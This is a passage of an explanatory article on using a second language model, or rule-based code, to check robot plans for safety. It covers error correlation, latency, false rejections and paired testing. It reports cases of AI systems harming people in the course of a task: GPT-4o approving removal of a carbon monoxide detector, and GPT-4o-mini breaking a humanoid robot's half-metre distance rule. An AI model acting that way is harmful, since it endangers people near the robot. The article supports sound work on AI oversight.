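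The researchers also ran an ablation, switching parts of the method on and off. They attributed the improvement to independent checks, meaning checks written by a model that hasn't seen the solution, rather than to the random test inputs. X-SGRV combines independent checks with a change of model family, so its perfect record doesn't show how much another vendor's model adds.

Robot requests are also harder to check this way. A mathematics problem includes everything needed to test an answer, but a request to move a pan leaves out relevant details such as the dishcloth. A model can also write the wrong conditions, as GPT-4o did when SafePlan approved removing a carbon monoxide detector.

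### Checks without a language model

Ordinary code can find missing steps without a second language model. The checker in *SAGE* is about 250 lines of code that track where the robot is, what it is holding and which containers are open. The code blocks any action that breaks a rule and gives the reason. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds.

This checker blocked 206 actions across four models and 38 simulated household tasks. Its benefit depended on the planner. The table shows how much it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted.

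| How the planner worked | Gain from the checker |
|---|---|
| Wrote the plan directly | 10.7 points |
| Reasoned step by step first | 8.1 points |
| Split the task into sub-goals | 4.1 points |
| Used SAGE, which already checks plans as it writes them | 1.6 points |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. The better planners made fewer mistakes for the checker to catch. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with feedback from a verifier built around VAL. On Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.5% to 69.5%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 99.1% to 100%.

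It is worth measuring how often the planner fails before paying for a second vendor's model. In the real-robot tests in *Verify2Act*, the planner already proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes, so even a perfect checker could have improved only the other 7%.

Ordinary code should also enforce fixed numerical limits. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave models simple rules for a humanoid robot, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. GPT-4o-mini broke the rules up to 13 times in a session of 100 commands, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke them rarely or never. A program connected to a reliable distance sensor can enforce the half-metre limit every time, without a change of vendor.

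A symbolic verifier can also intervene while the planner is still reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planner pauses at words such as "wait" and writes out its plan so far, which VAL then tests. Depending on the result, the planner continues, receives an explanation of the error, or stops because the plan is already valid. Without this help, the models revised fewer than 37% of the intermediate plans that broke a rule. With the verifier, the largest model's success rate on five kinds of planning problem rose from 82.8% to 93.2%, while its average planning time stayed about the same.

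Xu and colleagues caution that VAL's approval means only that a plan is valid under the description and rules VAL receives. It doesn't rule out errors in translating the task into that description, missing rules, or failures of perception and physical execution. In their robot-arm demonstration, a vision-language model turned a camera image into the list of starting facts, so VAL could not have caught the error if the model had left out an object.

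If a second vendor's model also receives the camera image, it might recognise a hazard that no rule covers, or an object that the planner's model misread.

### What a second vendor costs

Any language-model check takes time. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports that planning an assembly task took about 18 seconds and that an internal check added about 13 seconds. Replacing a same-model checker with another vendor's model does not necessarily make the check slower. If the robot runs both checkers at once, it has to wait for the slower answer.

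Bajrami and colleagues measured median delays of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command for the three vendors' cloud models. The slowest 5% of commands took at least 8.5 to 13 seconds, depending on the model. If two services' delays are unrelated, at least one of them will be that slow on nearly 10% of checks.

Sometimes no answer arrives in time. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that sent its decisions to a faster computer over a local network, and 0.4% of them timed out. A connection to an outside vendor could well be less reliable. The robot needs a safe default for these cases. Standing still is a poor default in some situations, such as when a burner is on.

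When a robot runs its models on board, a second vendor's model can take up too much memory. *SAGE* ran a 14-billion-parameter planner on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, using 27 of its 64 gigabytes of memory. Two different models of that size would need about 54 gigabytes, leaving only about 10 for everything else. A same-model checker can reuse the weights already in memory.

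Either kind of checker will be slow on such a computer. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, ran the much smaller Qwen3-4B on an Orin. It generated 10 tokens a second when the computer was otherwise idle and 5.9 when the computer was also processing camera images. With a limit of 640 tokens, its reasoning took 54 seconds on average in the first case and 92 in the second. *DynaHMRC* (2026) reports faster calls with the same model, between 6.5 and 20 seconds. Making the model answer immediately is risky. In Iqbal's tests, the robot entered a closed corridor in about a quarter of runs when the model did this, compared with about 1% after full reasoning.

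If either checker can block a plan, adding a second checker can increase false rejections. Two checkers that each wrongly reject 10% of safe plans will together reject between 10% and 20% of them. The total is 10% if they reject the same plans, 19% if their errors are independent, and 20% if they never reject the same plan. A pair that makes different mistakes will therefore reject more safe plans, though it will also miss fewer unsafe ones.

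### Testing both checkers on the planner's own mistakes

A builder can't determine from a published average whether a second vendor's model is worth using. The builder needs to test the pair on unsafe plans written by the planner that the robot will use.

Suppose a builder runs that planner on varied household tasks until it has written 200 unsafe plans. People or a simulator, not a vote among language models, should decide which plans are unsafe. Both checkers then judge all 200 plans in fresh conversations, with the same prompt and the same view of the room.

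In this invented example, the same-model checker misses 60 of the plans and the different-family checker misses 44. Both miss the same 30:

| | Different-family checker catches the plan | Different-family checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-model checker catches the plan** | 126 | 14 |
| **Same-model checker misses it** | 30 | 30 |

Only the 44 plans on which the checkers disagree help show which one is better. The different-family checker is right on 30 of these and the same-model checker on 14. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.3% of the time. This is McNemar's exact test.

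The different-family checker misses 44 of the 200 unsafe plans and the same-model checker misses 60, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. The different-family checker is probably better, but its advantage could be small. Testing both checkers on the same plans makes the result clearer. If the misses had come from two separate sets of 200 plans, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the checkers were equally good.

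Detecting a smaller advantage would require many more plans. With the same amount of disagreement, the builder would need about 1,100 unsafe plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap. The plans also have to differ, since fifty versions of one hot-pan scene provide much less evidence than fifty separate hazards.

The 30 shared misses matter most because these unsafe plans would get through even if both checkers had a veto. They make up 15% of the unsafe plans and are more than twice the 13 expected if the checkers' errors were independent. Resolving the 44 disagreements would not stop any of these 30 plans.

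Adding checkers with the same weaknesses would help less than adding independent ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half of the answers are wrong, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times the share if the checks were independent.

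Reading the 30 plans is likely to be more useful than adding a third vendor. If the scene description left out the dishcloth, the checkers need more complete information about the kitchen. If a plan broke a rule that somebody can write down, a symbolic verifier can catch later plans that break it. If neither model recognised a hazard, the builder may need to train a checker on that kind of hazard or have a person approve plans that involve it.

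The test should also include a second run of the same-model checker. Language models don't always give the same verdict twice, so some of the other vendor's 30 extra catches might come from checking the plans again. If a repeat run caught 12 of the 60 missed plans, adding the other vendor's model would catch only 18 more than repeating the original check.

### Adding safe plans

Both checkers must also judge safe plans from the same planner, perhaps another 200. Otherwise a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

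*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a paired test like this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them, and then it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each reviewed all 100 solutions. Gemini caught 85% of its own wrong answers, while gpt-oss caught 56% of them. That result alone would make the same-model checker look much better.

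But Gemini also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, while gpt-oss rejected one, which Gemini had rejected too. Gemini was therefore alone in rejecting 17 correct answers, and gpt-oss was alone in rejecting none. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than twice in 100,000 tries. After one round of revision, the number of correct answers rose from 52 to 58 with Gemini's reviews and to 64 with gpt-oss's, although the difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance.

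Part of the difference in strictness arose because Tanveer counted unreadable reviews, about 16% of those from gpt-oss, as approvals. A robot should probably treat an unreadable safety check as a rejection. The builder should apply the same rule in the test, or the measured error rates won't match those of the working robot.

The two sets of results can be combined into an estimate for everyday use. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are unsafe and each checker in the invented example blocks 10% of the safe ones. If the checkers never block the same safe plan, the results are:

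| Who can block a plan | Unsafe plans passed | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model checker | 15 | 95 |
| Different-family checker | 11 | 95 |
| Either checker | 7.5 | 190 |

Replacing the same-model checker with a second vendor's model stops four more unsafe plans without adding any false rejections. Using both checkers stops another three or four but causes up to 95 more false rejections. That could be acceptable for a robot that works around a lit stove and excessive for one that folds laundry.

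### Repeating the test after an update

These results apply only to the versions tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) warns that a vendor can replace the model behind a name without the customer's involvement, and nothing in an old test result will show that it is out of date. With two vendors, an update from either one can change how the planner and checker work together.

A model's verdicts can change a lot between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had earlier and later versions of the same models review the same research papers with the same prompts. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which came out about seven months apart, and by 53 points between two Gemini models.

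In a smaller comparison, the two Opus versions still ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. If a plan checker gives danger scores, resetting the cut-off after an update might therefore restore much of its earlier behaviour. This isn't possible if the checker answers only "accept" or "reject".

Even a minor update can change which proposals a judge ranks highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the judge's top 30%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that strictness changed in all five updates it examined, with no consistent direction even within one vendor's models.

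*RADE* (2026) recommends testing the system after each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set, and measuring how often its decisions change. If the vendor updates a checker, the builder can use the original 200 unsafe and 200 safe plans as the fixed set and read every plan that gets a new verdict. Some of the new verdicts may be improvements.

An update to the planner requires more work. The new version will make different mistakes, so the builder has to collect new unsafe plans and test both checkers again, even if neither checker has changed.
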